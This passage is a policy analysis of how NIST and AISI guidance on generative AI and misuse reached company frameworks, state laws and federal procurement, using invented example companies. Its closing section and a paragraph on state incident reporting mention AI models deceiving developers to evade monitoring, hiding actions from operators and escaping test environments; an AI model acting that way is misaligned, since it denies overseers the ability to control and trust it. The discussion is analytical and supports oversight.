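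Unlike AISI, OpenAI kept thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decided in advance which safeguards they would require. In this respect, OpenAI's policy is closer to AISI's first draft than to its second.

AISI suggested that developers consider drills for responding to misuse. OpenAI deprioritized its own safety drills and shifted its attention to continuous red-teaming.

Only the change on elicitation looks much like a result of NIST's influence, and it has other plausible sources. At least one method clearly came from OpenAI, whose 2024 uplift study AISI cited as an example. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI still tests information on five stages of creating a biological threat, much as that study did, and refers readers to its o1 and Operator system cards for more on its evaluations. A reader who saw only AISI's guidance and OpenAI's later tests could wrongly conclude that OpenAI took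 the method from AISI.

The company policies in the endnotes to AISI's first draft fit the same pattern, and the companies describe regulation similarly. Anthropic supported California's bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. It published a compliance framework under the law on December 19, 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. Anthropic says that much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years, and it dates its policy on extreme risks to 2023.

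Google wants future standards to develop in the same way. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes an organisation that would promote standards for frontier developers, "building on efforts like Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework" and similar work at other labs. These companies have an interest in presenting their own policies as the basis for regulation, since rules based on what they already do cost them less. But the dates support Anthropic's account, and the misuse guidance's endnotes support the broader claim that NIST learned from the leading developers.

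As well as recording what companies did, AISI drew heavily on academic work and had to decide which practices to recommend to everyone. It probably combined the leading companies' policies with outside research, so those companies would have had little need to consult the guidance for the parts based on their own policies.

Leading developers' practices have also changed since AISI recorded them. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how Anthropic has moved away from tiered safety levels with predefined safeguards and toward regular risk reports, in which the company has to argue that its models are safe enough. Version 3.3 of the policy took effect in May 2026. The misuse guidance was still in its January 2025 draft, so a developer following it would be copying the field's earlier practices.

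### Whether smaller developers and deployers gained more

Companies without a safety team have more to learn from the guidance, at least in principle, than Anthropic, which already had people who knew how to plan a red-team exercise. A small developer can get a list of practices, references and sample documentation for free.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in its second draft that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, but it doesn't say which practices a small developer should adopt first. It also suggests that companies adapting or deploying someone else's model start with information from the original developer, then pay particular attention to the objectives on mitigating risk and responding to misuse.

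Suppose a company with 30 employees takes an open model and trains it further to answer chemistry questions. It can't afford a laboratory trial, but it can ask the original and adapted models the same questions to see whether the extra training increased dangerous knowledge or weakened refusals. It can also monitor how customers use the product. AISI's decision to direct information towards deployers and other developers weakened public accountability, but it is useful to this company, which needs the original developer's test results to know where to start.

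It is hard to establish whether companies have done this. Legal advice in the National Law Review recommends that businesses writing a frontier framework align it with established standards "such as NIST AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC 42001". NIST AI 600-1 is the Profile, so lawyers are at least directing clients to it. Like the Secure Controls Framework's mapping, this is evidence of demand for the Profile, but it doesn't show that a company ran a different test or delayed a product.

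Developers can also use METR's sample framework as an alternative to the misuse guidance. METR released it into the public domain, with example language and blank sections for a company to fill in. A small developer that mainly needs a policy for its website would find that much easier than working through the 20 practices in AISI's draft. The draft is more useful for designing tests, but a company can publish a framework without doing much testing, and outsiders may not notice.

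### The value of writing down existing practice

Guidance can be valuable even if the leading developers don't change anything because of it, since their practices can become a minimum for companies that would otherwise do less. Lawfare similarly points out that California's law formalizes what a few companies already did but also requires transparency from those that had not followed best practices, such as xAI.

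xAI's 2026 framework is some evidence that this works. The company adopted the EU code's risk categories, and its text closely matches a compliance document from a company with more established policies. It now states that it will release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. That is a public commitment people can hold it to, although the missing risk tiers make it hard to tell what "acceptable" means. But the EU code is tied to a law, and xAI had legal reasons to follow it. The example supports writing down good practice more than it supports leaving the result voluntary.

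A public rule also makes it harder for a company to lower its standards later. Anthropic argues that California's law stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. The misuse guidance can't stop them, but outsiders can compare a company's rewritten policy with it, as long as the guidance doesn't change too. AISI removed its risk thresholds after six months, so a company that dropped its own thresholds in 2025 could have cited the government's latest draft in support.

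Guidance based on the leading developers' policies can also carry over their blind spots and commercial preferences. A standard built on Google DeepMind's framework, for example, would presumably suit that company. AISI reduced this problem by inviting public comments and citing independent research, which is a good reason for a public body, rather than the companies, to write the guidance.

Leading developers may also benefit if their competitors improve their safeguards. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It would have to find that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Guidance that persuaded a less careful company to protect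 its model properly would remove one reason for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards. The guidance would then have reduced risk without any change to OpenAI's framework.

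## State laws that refer to NIST's AI guidance

A California law requires large developers to explain how they use "national standards" but doesn't name any. It is the most likely reason that OpenAI mentioned the AI RMF in 2026. New York and Illinois have followed California. Texas has gone further and named the Generative AI Profile in a statute. Colorado passed a law that gave weight to the AI RMF, then replaced it before it took effect.

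These laws use three mechanisms. A legal defence for compliance protects a company that has broken the law if it followed a named framework. A presumption of reasonable care means that, where the law requires companies to be careful, the court assumes a company was careful unless the state proves otherwise. A duty to explain lets a company choose its own standards but requires it to publish its choice. None of the three requires a company to follow NIST's guidance, but each can change what the company gains or risks by doing so.

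### The Profile in Texas law

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans a short list of uses. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, although state agencies can penalize companies they license.

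The reference to NIST is in section 552.105(e), which lists the cases in which a court may not find a defendant liable. One is that the defendant "discovers a violation of this chapter" in any of these ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred;
- through testing, including red-teaming;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
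- through "an internal review process", if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version of" the Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI.

Following the Profile is therefore not a defence on its own. This clause would not protect a company that carried out all 212 actions but missed the violation. If a company found the violation by red-teaming, it wouldn't need the Profile. The reference to NIST matters only when a company finds a violation through an internal review that doesn't count as testing, and even then the company could rely on a different framework, such as ISO 42001.

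The act also gives every defendant "a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care", whether or not the defendant follows a framework. This presumption seems to add little, because none of the bans in the chapter mentions reasonable care and most depend on intent.

The Profile is also less useful in Texas because the act bans only intentional discrimination, and a difference in outcomes between groups isn't enough by itself to prove intent. A Texas Legislature analysis of the bill reported testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias. The Profile's most detailed test would help a company find that kind of bias.

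### An invented enforcement case

Suppose a recruitment agency in Houston uses a language model to rank job applicants. In March, a manager tells the system to mark down anyone who seems to be over 55, and it rejects 40 people for that reason. In June, the agency reads the system's instructions during its quarterly review and finds the manager's addition. By then, one of the rejected applicants has complained through the attorney general's website.

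The attorney general can now demand information about the system, including its data, its known limitations and the metrics Harrow uses to evaluate it. Age is a protected characteristic, and the written instruction is good evidence of intent, so the attorney general notifies Harrow that it has broken the law.

Harrow then has 60 days to fix the problem. If it removes the instruction, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general can't sue. This case, and probably many others, would then end without anyone consulting the Profile.

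The defence becomes important if the violation can't be cured, perhaps because other people now have the jobs. The penalty for an uncurable violation is between $80,000 and $200,000. The act doesn't specify whether Harrow committed one violation by deploying the system or 40 by rejecting the applicants, so the total could be from $80,000 to $8 million.

To use the clause about the Profile, Harrow has to show that it discovered the violation through an internal review process and that it substantially complied with the Profile or another recognized framework. Dated records of the June review should prove the first point. But if Harrow's directors had approved the instruction in March, they could hardly claim to have discovered the violation in June.

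Substantial compliance is harder to show, because the act doesn't define it and NIST tells organisations to choose the actions that suit them. Harrow might list 60 actions it adopted and explain why it left out the rest. The attorney general could reply that Harrow skipped MS-2.11-002, which compares results for different groups and might have exposed the problem in March. A court would have to decide whether a company can substantially comply while omitting the action most relevant to the harm. The sensible answer is no, but Harrow has a decent argument based on NIST's advice.

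Harrow may have easier arguments. It discovered the violation through testing if its reviewers ran sample applications through the system, or through feedback if the applicant complained to Harrow before the review. Under a literal reading, even the attorney general's notice is feedback from a "person who believes a violation has occurred", but a court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat almost every case.

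The clause also doesn't require Harrow to fix what it finds. If the review found the instruction in June and the manager kept using it until September, Harrow would still have "discovered" the violation. A court might read a duty to act promptly into the clause, but its text doesn't include one.

### What happens when NIST changes the text

The July 2024 version of the Profile is still the most recent. If NIST publishes a new one, the standard for the Texas defence changes the same day, without a vote by the Texas legislature or a transition period. The act doesn't specify which date determines the version that applies. Suppose NIST publishes a revision in August, after Harrow's June review but before its trial. Harrow could only have followed the old version, so the fairest reading is that compliance depends on the version available at the time of the review.

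A revision could also remove the Profile's actions on bias, which are the part most relevant to a discrimination claim. The White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. If NIST applied the same instruction to the Profile and deleted those actions, Harrow could comply with the new version without testing for discrimination. Federal officials would then have reduced the work needed for a defence against a Texas discrimination claim, whether or not Texas legislators wanted that.

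If NIST withdrew the Profile without replacing it, a court could decide that the July 2024 text was still the most recent version, or that no version remained. A new title would raise a similar question, because the act identifies the Profile by its full name. That name includes "Artificial Intelligence" twice, and NIST would presumably have to write "Super Intelligence" in a revision. Harrow might still have a defence in either case, because the act also accepts other recognized frameworks. This makes the reference to the Profile less important but the defence much more durable.

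Texas could have avoided these questions by naming the July 2024 version. But that version is already out of date on biological weapons, and the legislature would have had to amend the law to adopt anything better.

### The presumption Colorado repealed

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) says that Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with risk management programmes and impact assessments. GLACIS (2026), a vendor, reports that the law included a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care linked to the AI RMF and ISO 42001. The AI RMF is NIST's general framework, not the Generative AI Profile.

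The presumption could have been valuable because reasonable care was the law's central duty. If a lender had followed the AI RMF, the court would have begun by presuming that it had used reasonable care, even if its system had treated some applicants unfairly. The attorney general would then have needed evidence that the lender had been careless.

The law never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations", warning of complex compliance requirements and a patchwork of state laws. The legislature later delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. xAI then challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement.

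On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. It covers automated systems that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Companies must tell people that they use such a system and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. They must also let people correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a human review the decision. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

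None of these duties refers to NIST. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the replacement also drops the duty of care. A presumption of reasonable care would therefore have nothing to apply to. The civil liberties group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

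Colorado's experience suggests that the effect of a reference to NIST depends on the strength of the legal duty attached to it. If the law no longer requires care, a company has little reason to seek a presumption that it took care.

### Duties to explain in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies mainly to large frontier developers. These are companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, starting with "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

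The Governor of California (2025) summarized this as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" such standards. The statute requires less than that, since a developer could arguably comply by explaining that it considered the AI RMF and used very little of it.

New York adopted a similar duty in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois did so in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The differences between the three laws affect how much a reference to a standard is worth:

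| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" incorporating standards | "In detail" how the developer "handles" it | How the developer "approaches" it |
| When the framework duty begins | Already in force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
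| Yearly independent audit required | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| State duties that federal guidance could satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |

None of the three laws defines "national standards". The AI RMF could plausibly qualify, since a federal agency wrote it, although NIST calls it a framework. OpenAI's single sentence about the AI RMF may be enough for California, but it looks too brief for New York, which requires a detailed description. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models (2026)* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so the office may be able to clarify how much detail is enough.

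A developer can also make a standard binding on itself by promising to follow it. All three states require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and ban materially false statements about that compliance. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. xAI, for example, says it integrates the AI RMF into its benchmarks and safeguards. It could be liable if that statement were materially false, unless it had made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

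The unfortunate side effect is that vague promises are safer for developers. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, could break a promise to run an uplift study before every major release, but it could hardly violate a statement saying only that NIST's work "informed" its approach.

### Swapping state duties for federal guidance

Under all three laws, voluntary federal guidance could also become binding on developers that choose to follow it. A state agency can designate federal laws, regulations or "guidance documents" whose rules on incident reporting are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. The state treats the developer as complying if it meets that document's standards, but failing to meet them violates state law.

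In California and New York, following a federal document can replace only the state's incident-reporting requirements. In Illinois, it can replace the requirements of the whole act, but the federal document must also require independent audits. NIST's voluntary guidance can recommend an audit but can't require one, so it probably wouldn't qualify. NIST's work could also affect the definitions in California's law, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, partly to reflect "widely accepted national and international standards".

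### The misuse guidance has no place of its own

No known state law mentions the misuse guidance. A developer could still cite the guidance when explaining which best practices it uses, since the frontier laws don't exclude drafts, but calling an unfinished document a national standard would be hard to justify.

The misuse guidance would also be a poor candidate for designation. In all three states, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The guidance doesn't cover such cases. Its advice to report misuse to incident databases is also much looser than a duty to tell a state agency within 15 days or 72 hours.

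In Texas, Harrow could try to present the draft as another recognized framework, but it would offer little help with age discrimination. The draft overlaps more with the act's ban on systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, though a company building such a system is unlikely to follow AISI's seven objectives.

One idea in the frontier laws does resemble the guidance. All three exclude from "catastrophic risk" any information that the public could already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a version of marginal risk that compares a model with sources such as the internet, but not with other foundation models. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a rival's model or an earlier one, although it could under AISI's guidance. Legislators may have taken the idea from earlier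 research rather than from AISI.

### Federal attempts to override the states

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directs the Justice Department to identify and challenge state AI laws that may unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so the administration needs Congress to pass a law that overrides it or a court to strike it down.

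LawFuel describes the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado as the first time the federal government had sought to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued mainly that the law's diversity provisions violated equal protection, so the reference to NIST was not the main target. The judge paused enforcement on a joint motion, and the legislature replaced the law a few weeks later. The federal government got much of what it wanted without a ruling on its argument, so the case is a weak guide to how other state laws would fare.

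The order has not stopped other states from legislating. New York completed its law in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws have together created a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in those states as well as everywhere else. As of October 2026, no federal statute was known to override them.

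Some governors have prepared for the possibility of federal AI rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that the state would need to align its rules with any national standards that maintained or exceeded SB 53's protections, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). In the statement filed with the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's act (2025), the governor of Texas told state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law prohibited the act's enforcement.

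Under a broad federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, companies would no longer need the defence in the Texas act. Congress could also refer to NIST's guidance in its own statute. The effect of those references would depend on the duty attached to them, as it did in Colorado.

### Paperwork or risk management

A compliance defence can reward companies for having the right documents. Harrow could fill in a mapping like the Secure Controls Framework's without testing anything. "Substantially complies" is vague enough that a court might give more weight to a long file than to a short record of one good test. The company wouldn't have to show that following the framework had reduced anyone's risk.

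The Texas clause is better than this objection suggests, because Harrow needs more than a file to get the defence. It must find the violation. The defence also removes a perverse incentive. Without some protection, a company that looks for its own violations creates evidence that the attorney general can demand, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody look.

The strength of the new incentive depends on the penalties. Suppose Harrow's reviews cost $50,000 a year, and each year it has a 2% chance of facing a case it would lose without the defence. If the court counts one violation with a $200,000 penalty, the defence is worth $4,000 a year. If it counts 40 violations at $200,000 each, the defence is worth $160,000 a year. Only in the second case does the defence alone justify the cost of the reviews. The 60-day chance to fix a violation lowers the defence's value.

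Texas therefore gives companies a modest reason to look for violations but only a weak reason to use NIST's Profile to find them. Colorado's original law would have given them more reason to adopt a framework, but it also seems more open to the paperwork objection if companies could earn the presumption by following the AI RMF without finding any violations.

Developers can easily meet California's duty to explain with a well-written document. From 2028, the Illinois audits should make relying on a document alone harder. Auditors will have access to unredacted material, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer substantially complied. If xAI still claims then that it builds the AI RMF into its benchmarks, an auditor can ask which benchmark it changed to do so.

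## Federal purchasing rules and contracts

The federal government can also use its purchasing to give NIST's advice practical force. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the government as the largest single buyer in the US economy. It can refuse to buy products that don't meet its conditions, without needing any power to regulate AI companies.

Agencies take their purchasing rules partly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls OMB's AI memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. In 2024, OMB used the Profile to write such procedures, but its three 2025 memoranda on AI don't name the AI RMF, the Profile or the misuse guidance.

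### How advice becomes a contract term

OMB's memoranda bind agencies, not companies, so their requirements reach developers through contracts. When OMB requires contracts to cover something, each agency puts matching language in its solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. The winning company signs a contract containing that language, which the agency can then enforce. If OMB only recommends something, an agency can leave it out.

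Suppose a federal benefits office buys a chatbot for its staff from Calder, an invented reseller that built its product on Larkfield's model Heron. The office has a contract with Calder but not with Larkfield.

### The 2024 memoranda

OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, in March 2024. NIST had not yet published even a draft of the Profile or the misuse guidance, so OMB could have cited only the AI RMF among the three NIST documents. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, as Friedland (2024) notes in *OMB Issues Guidance on Responsible AI Acquisition*. When buying AI, they were to obtain adequate documentation, according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert.

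OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) turned that general advice into detailed rules for contracts. OMB recommended the AI RMF as a source of best practices and suggested in a footnote that the Profile could help agencies identify risks. It took its definition of "confabulations" from the Profile and, in another footnote, quoted the AI RMF to explain why AI systems may need larger maintenance budgets. None of these references made a NIST document mandatory.

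OMB drew on the Profile most in its rules for general-purpose generative AI, such as a chatbot that several parts of an agency share. Agencies had to include contract terms requiring the vendor to document its tests before and after deployment, the results of any red-teaming, and what it did about the problems it found. The documentation had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis for the vendor's conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce the results.

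OMB then encouraged agencies to have this documentation cover nine kinds of risk from the Profile, including weapons information, confabulation and information security. The list left out information integrity, environmental impacts and the value chain, although OMB dealt with watermarks and energy use elsewhere in the memorandum.

The nine risks have the names NIST used in its April 2024 draft, such as "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", and OMB's footnote links to that draft, although NIST had published the final version two months earlier. OMB therefore also reproduced the draft's definition of human-AI configuration, including a mention of mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour that NIST had since deleted. OMB probably did this by accident, but an agency could have relied on the definition to ask for red-team results on deception. Texas avoided this problem by referring to the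 Profile's most recent version.

OMB's rules on testing don't cite the misuse guidance, whose first draft had come out two months earlier. They did give AISI, the institute that wrote the guidance, a small role by letting agencies accept records of AISI's own tests as part of a vendor's documentation. An agency buying the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, could have used the American and British report on that model from November 2024. OMB also told agencies to require further documentation where appropriate.

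### A short time in force

The rules that used the Profile's list were in force only briefly. They were in OMB memorandum M-24-18, dated September 24, 2024. For most contracts, they applied to solicitations and renewals from March 23, 2025, 180 days after that date, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*. OMB replaced the memorandum on April 3, 2025.

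An agency that issued a solicitation in those 11 days would probably not have signed the contract until after the replacement. The rules took effect earlier, on December 1, 2024, for new contracts involving AI that affects rights or safety. If an agency bought a general-purpose chatbot for such a use in the next four months, its contract should have required the red-teaming documents. Agencies probably made few such purchases, because OMB wrote these rules for tools bought for general tasks such as office work. Some agencies may also have adopted the terms early. Even so, OMB's instructions probably led to few contracts that used the Profile.

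### What the 2025 replacements kept

The new administration couldn't simply cancel the 2024 memoranda, because Congress had required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB replaced both on April 3, 2025. When the White House (2025) announced the new policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

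OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, drops the references to NIST but still requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for agency decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to benefits. An agency that can't examine the model must test it from the outside, for instance by sending it questions and observing the answers. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement for a particular system.

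OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchasing. Agencies must test the products companies offer "to the greatest extent practicable", and their contracts must let them continue testing afterwards. For independent evaluations, an agency must use data it has defined itself and should keep that data from the vendor. This protects against the contamination that AISI warned about in the misuse guidance. In 2024, OMB had required similar terms only for AI that affects rights or safety. It strengthened the rules in 2025 by applying them to AI contracts more generally.

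However, in 2025 OMB removed the requirement to document red-teaming, along with the list of risks drawn from the Profile. It also removed a term under which vendors would tell agencies about serious incidents within 72 hours, or another period suited to their severity. A smaller edit affects what the public can learn. Under the 2024 rules, contracts couldn't stop agencies from "disclosing" how they test and what they find, but the 2025 rules protect only "internally disclosing" the vendor's methods and results.

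The 2025 rules are fairly practical for the benefits office. It could write 300 questions about eligibility, hide them from Calder, and buy the chatbot only if it answers 95% correctly. The office would learn much more about its own risk from this test than from Larkfield's red-team report, but nothing about whether Heron helps people carry out cyberattacks.

### System cards return for a different purpose

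In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) brought back requirements for vendor documentation. The memorandum implements President Trump's order that the language models agencies buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. For every language model they buy, agencies must now request an acceptable use policy; a card describing the model, system or data; resources for users; and a way to report outputs that violate those two principles.

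These cards may contain the kind of information that agencies had to obtain under the 2024 rules. But OMB doesn't specify which risks a card must cover. A developer that already publishes system cards can send one without running new tests.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask about red-teaming, but OMB suggests this only as a way of protecting against bias and doesn't list weapons or hacking. OMB also suggests asking for the results of tests with pairs of political prompts. For example, a tester might ask for a speech praising a politician from each party and check whether the model treats the requests alike.

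OMB's truthfulness principle overlaps somewhat with the Profile. A model that invents facts would fail the principle, and the Profile calls this failure confabulation. But OMB uses neither that word nor the Profile's suggested actions, so the overlap reflects a shared concern and is not evidence that OMB drew on the Profile.

Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB does ask agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. The criticism of self-evaluation is stronger, because a system card is the developer's own account. An agency could combine the card with its own tests under M-25-22, but those tests would mostly cover the agency's intended use.

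The requirement for testing and documentation changed with each memorandum:

| Memorandum | Main requirement | Use of NIST's documents |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, March 2024 | Agencies should obtain adequate documentation | Too early to cite the Profile or the misuse guidance |
| M-24-18, September 2024 | Vendors of general-purpose generative AI must document tests and red-teaming | AI RMF recommended; nine of the Profile's risks suggested as topics |
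| M-25-21, April 2025 | Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment | None named |
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Agencies must test offers where practicable, and contracts must allow later tests | None named |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Agencies must request a model, system or data card for each language model | None named |

### Standard clauses and actual contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies share, can supply standard language so that agencies don't have to write their own contract terms from scratch. In M-25-22, OMB gave GSA 200 days, until October 20, 2025, to build an online repository that could include standard clauses for AI contracts. That December, OMB was still saying that GSA's new sample terms on AI transparency would go into a shared repository "when available".

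Only executive branch agencies can use the repository, so outsiders can't check whether its clauses refer to the Profile. In 2024, OMB had wanted agencies to share such material publicly where possible. The 2025 memorandum calls for public buying guides, but a guide doesn't show which terms an agency used.

GSA was also working with CAISI on evaluation by March 2026, which could matter more than a citation in a contract. OMB expects agencies to test what they buy, but a benefits office may have nobody who knows how to test a language model. If the tests GSA offers to agencies used CAISI's methods, those methods could affect purchases even if no contract mentioned NIST.

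Agencies can still name NIST AI 600-1 in a solicitation or vendor questionnaire, but it is hard to tell how many do. OMB's 2025 memoranda don't call for the reference, so each mention would reflect a particular office's choice, and a few examples wouldn't be representative.

The wording of such a reference would also matter. Calder can answer yes to a questionnaire item on whether it "aligns with NIST AI 600-1" after adopting a handful of the Profile's 212 actions. The benefits office would get more from a term based on one action. A term based on MS-2.13-001, for example, could require Calder to estimate the error in its accuracy tests before it gets paid. That would be evidence that a contract had changed how a company tests its product.

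### Whether the terms reach developers

Purchasing can in principle produce every degree of uptake. M-24-18 cited the Profile and used its vocabulary, which is the second degree. A contract could go further by requiring a company to run a test it wouldn't otherwise have run. If the product failed that test and the agency bought a different product, the result would have changed a decision. Under M-26-04, agencies should label the documentation requirements as material to payment, which makes it easier to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

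The agency's decision is usually the one that changes, though, and the company that has to respond is often a reseller. In M-26-04, OMB acknowledges that when an agency buys through a third party, what it can learn depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. If Larkfield refuses to share its red-team results, Calder can't provide them. The office then has to accept less information or choose a product based on another model.

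One contract also gives Larkfield little reason to change its testing. Suppose Calder pays Larkfield $400,000 a year for the benefits office's use of Heron, and a good uplift study would cost $3 million. Larkfield would lose money by running the study just to keep this customer. If 50 agencies asked for the same study, $20 million a year would depend on it, and Larkfield would probably agree. A standard government-wide clause is therefore much more likely to influence developers than the same clause in one contract. Agencies that buy directly from a developer also have more influence, because they can put the requirement in the developer's own contract.

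A larger obstacle for the misuse guidance is that a buyer mostly cares about its own use of a product. The benefits office has good reason to test for confabulation, since it would suffer if its chatbot gave wrong answers, but it gains almost nothing from learning whether a stranger could use Heron to plan an attack. In M-25-21, OMB lists outputs that make intentional harm easier among the sources of risk, but it requires testing only for an agency's own high-impact uses.

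These rules often don't cover the agencies with the most reason to worry about weapons and cyberattacks. The purchasing memoranda of 2024 and 2025 exclude national security systems, and M-26-04 only encourages agencies to apply its terms to those systems. Ordinary federal contracts are therefore better suited to spreading the Profile's advice on accuracy and reliability than AISI's advice on misuse.

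## Why loss of control was left out, and what changed in October 2026

The Profile and the misuse guidance both leave out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions or escapes their oversight without anyone directing it to. Purchasing rules and state laws can't spread advice on this subject from documents that don't contain it. In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies published guidance that covers part of the subject.

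### How the two documents exclude it

Evading human control through deception was one of the three dangerous abilities in Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) copied the whole definition into a footnote of the misuse guidance. In the paragraph above that footnote, AISI listed weapons development, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images as its own examples of harm, but not evading human control.

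The definition determines which models the guidance covers, but not which harms. Suppose Larkfield's model Heron met the definition only because it was good at hiding its actions from the people running it. The guidance would advise Larkfield to look for people who might exploit that ability, but would offer no advice on checking whether Heron hides its actions without being asked.

AISI confirms the limit in another footnote, which excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety". An agent's escape from a test environment may not be an accident in the everyday sense, but the guidance still doesn't cover it, because nobody is deliberately misusing the model.

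AISI says that developers should manage other risks too, and it refers them to guidance that includes the AI RMF and the Profile. But the Profile also leaves out loss of control, because it excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI means generative AI). NIST added this exclusion after the April 2024 draft, and in the same revision it cut deceptive behaviour from the definition of human-AI configuration.

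The final Profile keeps a little material on deception. Under confabulation, NIST mentions that a model could falsely claim to be human, and it calls how models deceive people an emerging area of study. This material is about models misleading users rather than operators losing control of a system.

The Profile also quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops before the part about dangerous abilities. NIST probably didn't shorten the quotation to avoid the clause on human control, since the cut also removes weapons and cyberattacks, and NIST had made the same cut in the April draft, which still discussed deceptive AI.

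### Which reasons are documented

There are four plausible reasons for the omission. NIST documents only one of them as a reason, and only for the Profile.

The documented reason for leaving out loss of control is that NIST required empirical evidence for every risk in the Profile. The deception experiment that NIST cut from the draft didn't show that deceptive behaviour arises on its own, because the researchers had taught it to the model. NIST could reasonably have concluded that it had no evidence of the risk itself.

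However, NIST applied its evidence threshold less strictly to CBRN weapons. It wrote that AI may help people obtain them "in the future", reported studies that had found minimal help, and said existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it described. CBRN weapons had an evidence base only in the sense that people had studied the question. People had studied deception too, so the threshold can't fully explain why NIST kept CBRN weapons and dropped deception.

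It also doesn't explain the misuse guidance, where AISI covers "potential future misuse harms". AISI was willing to address harms that hadn't happened yet, as long as a person caused them deliberately.

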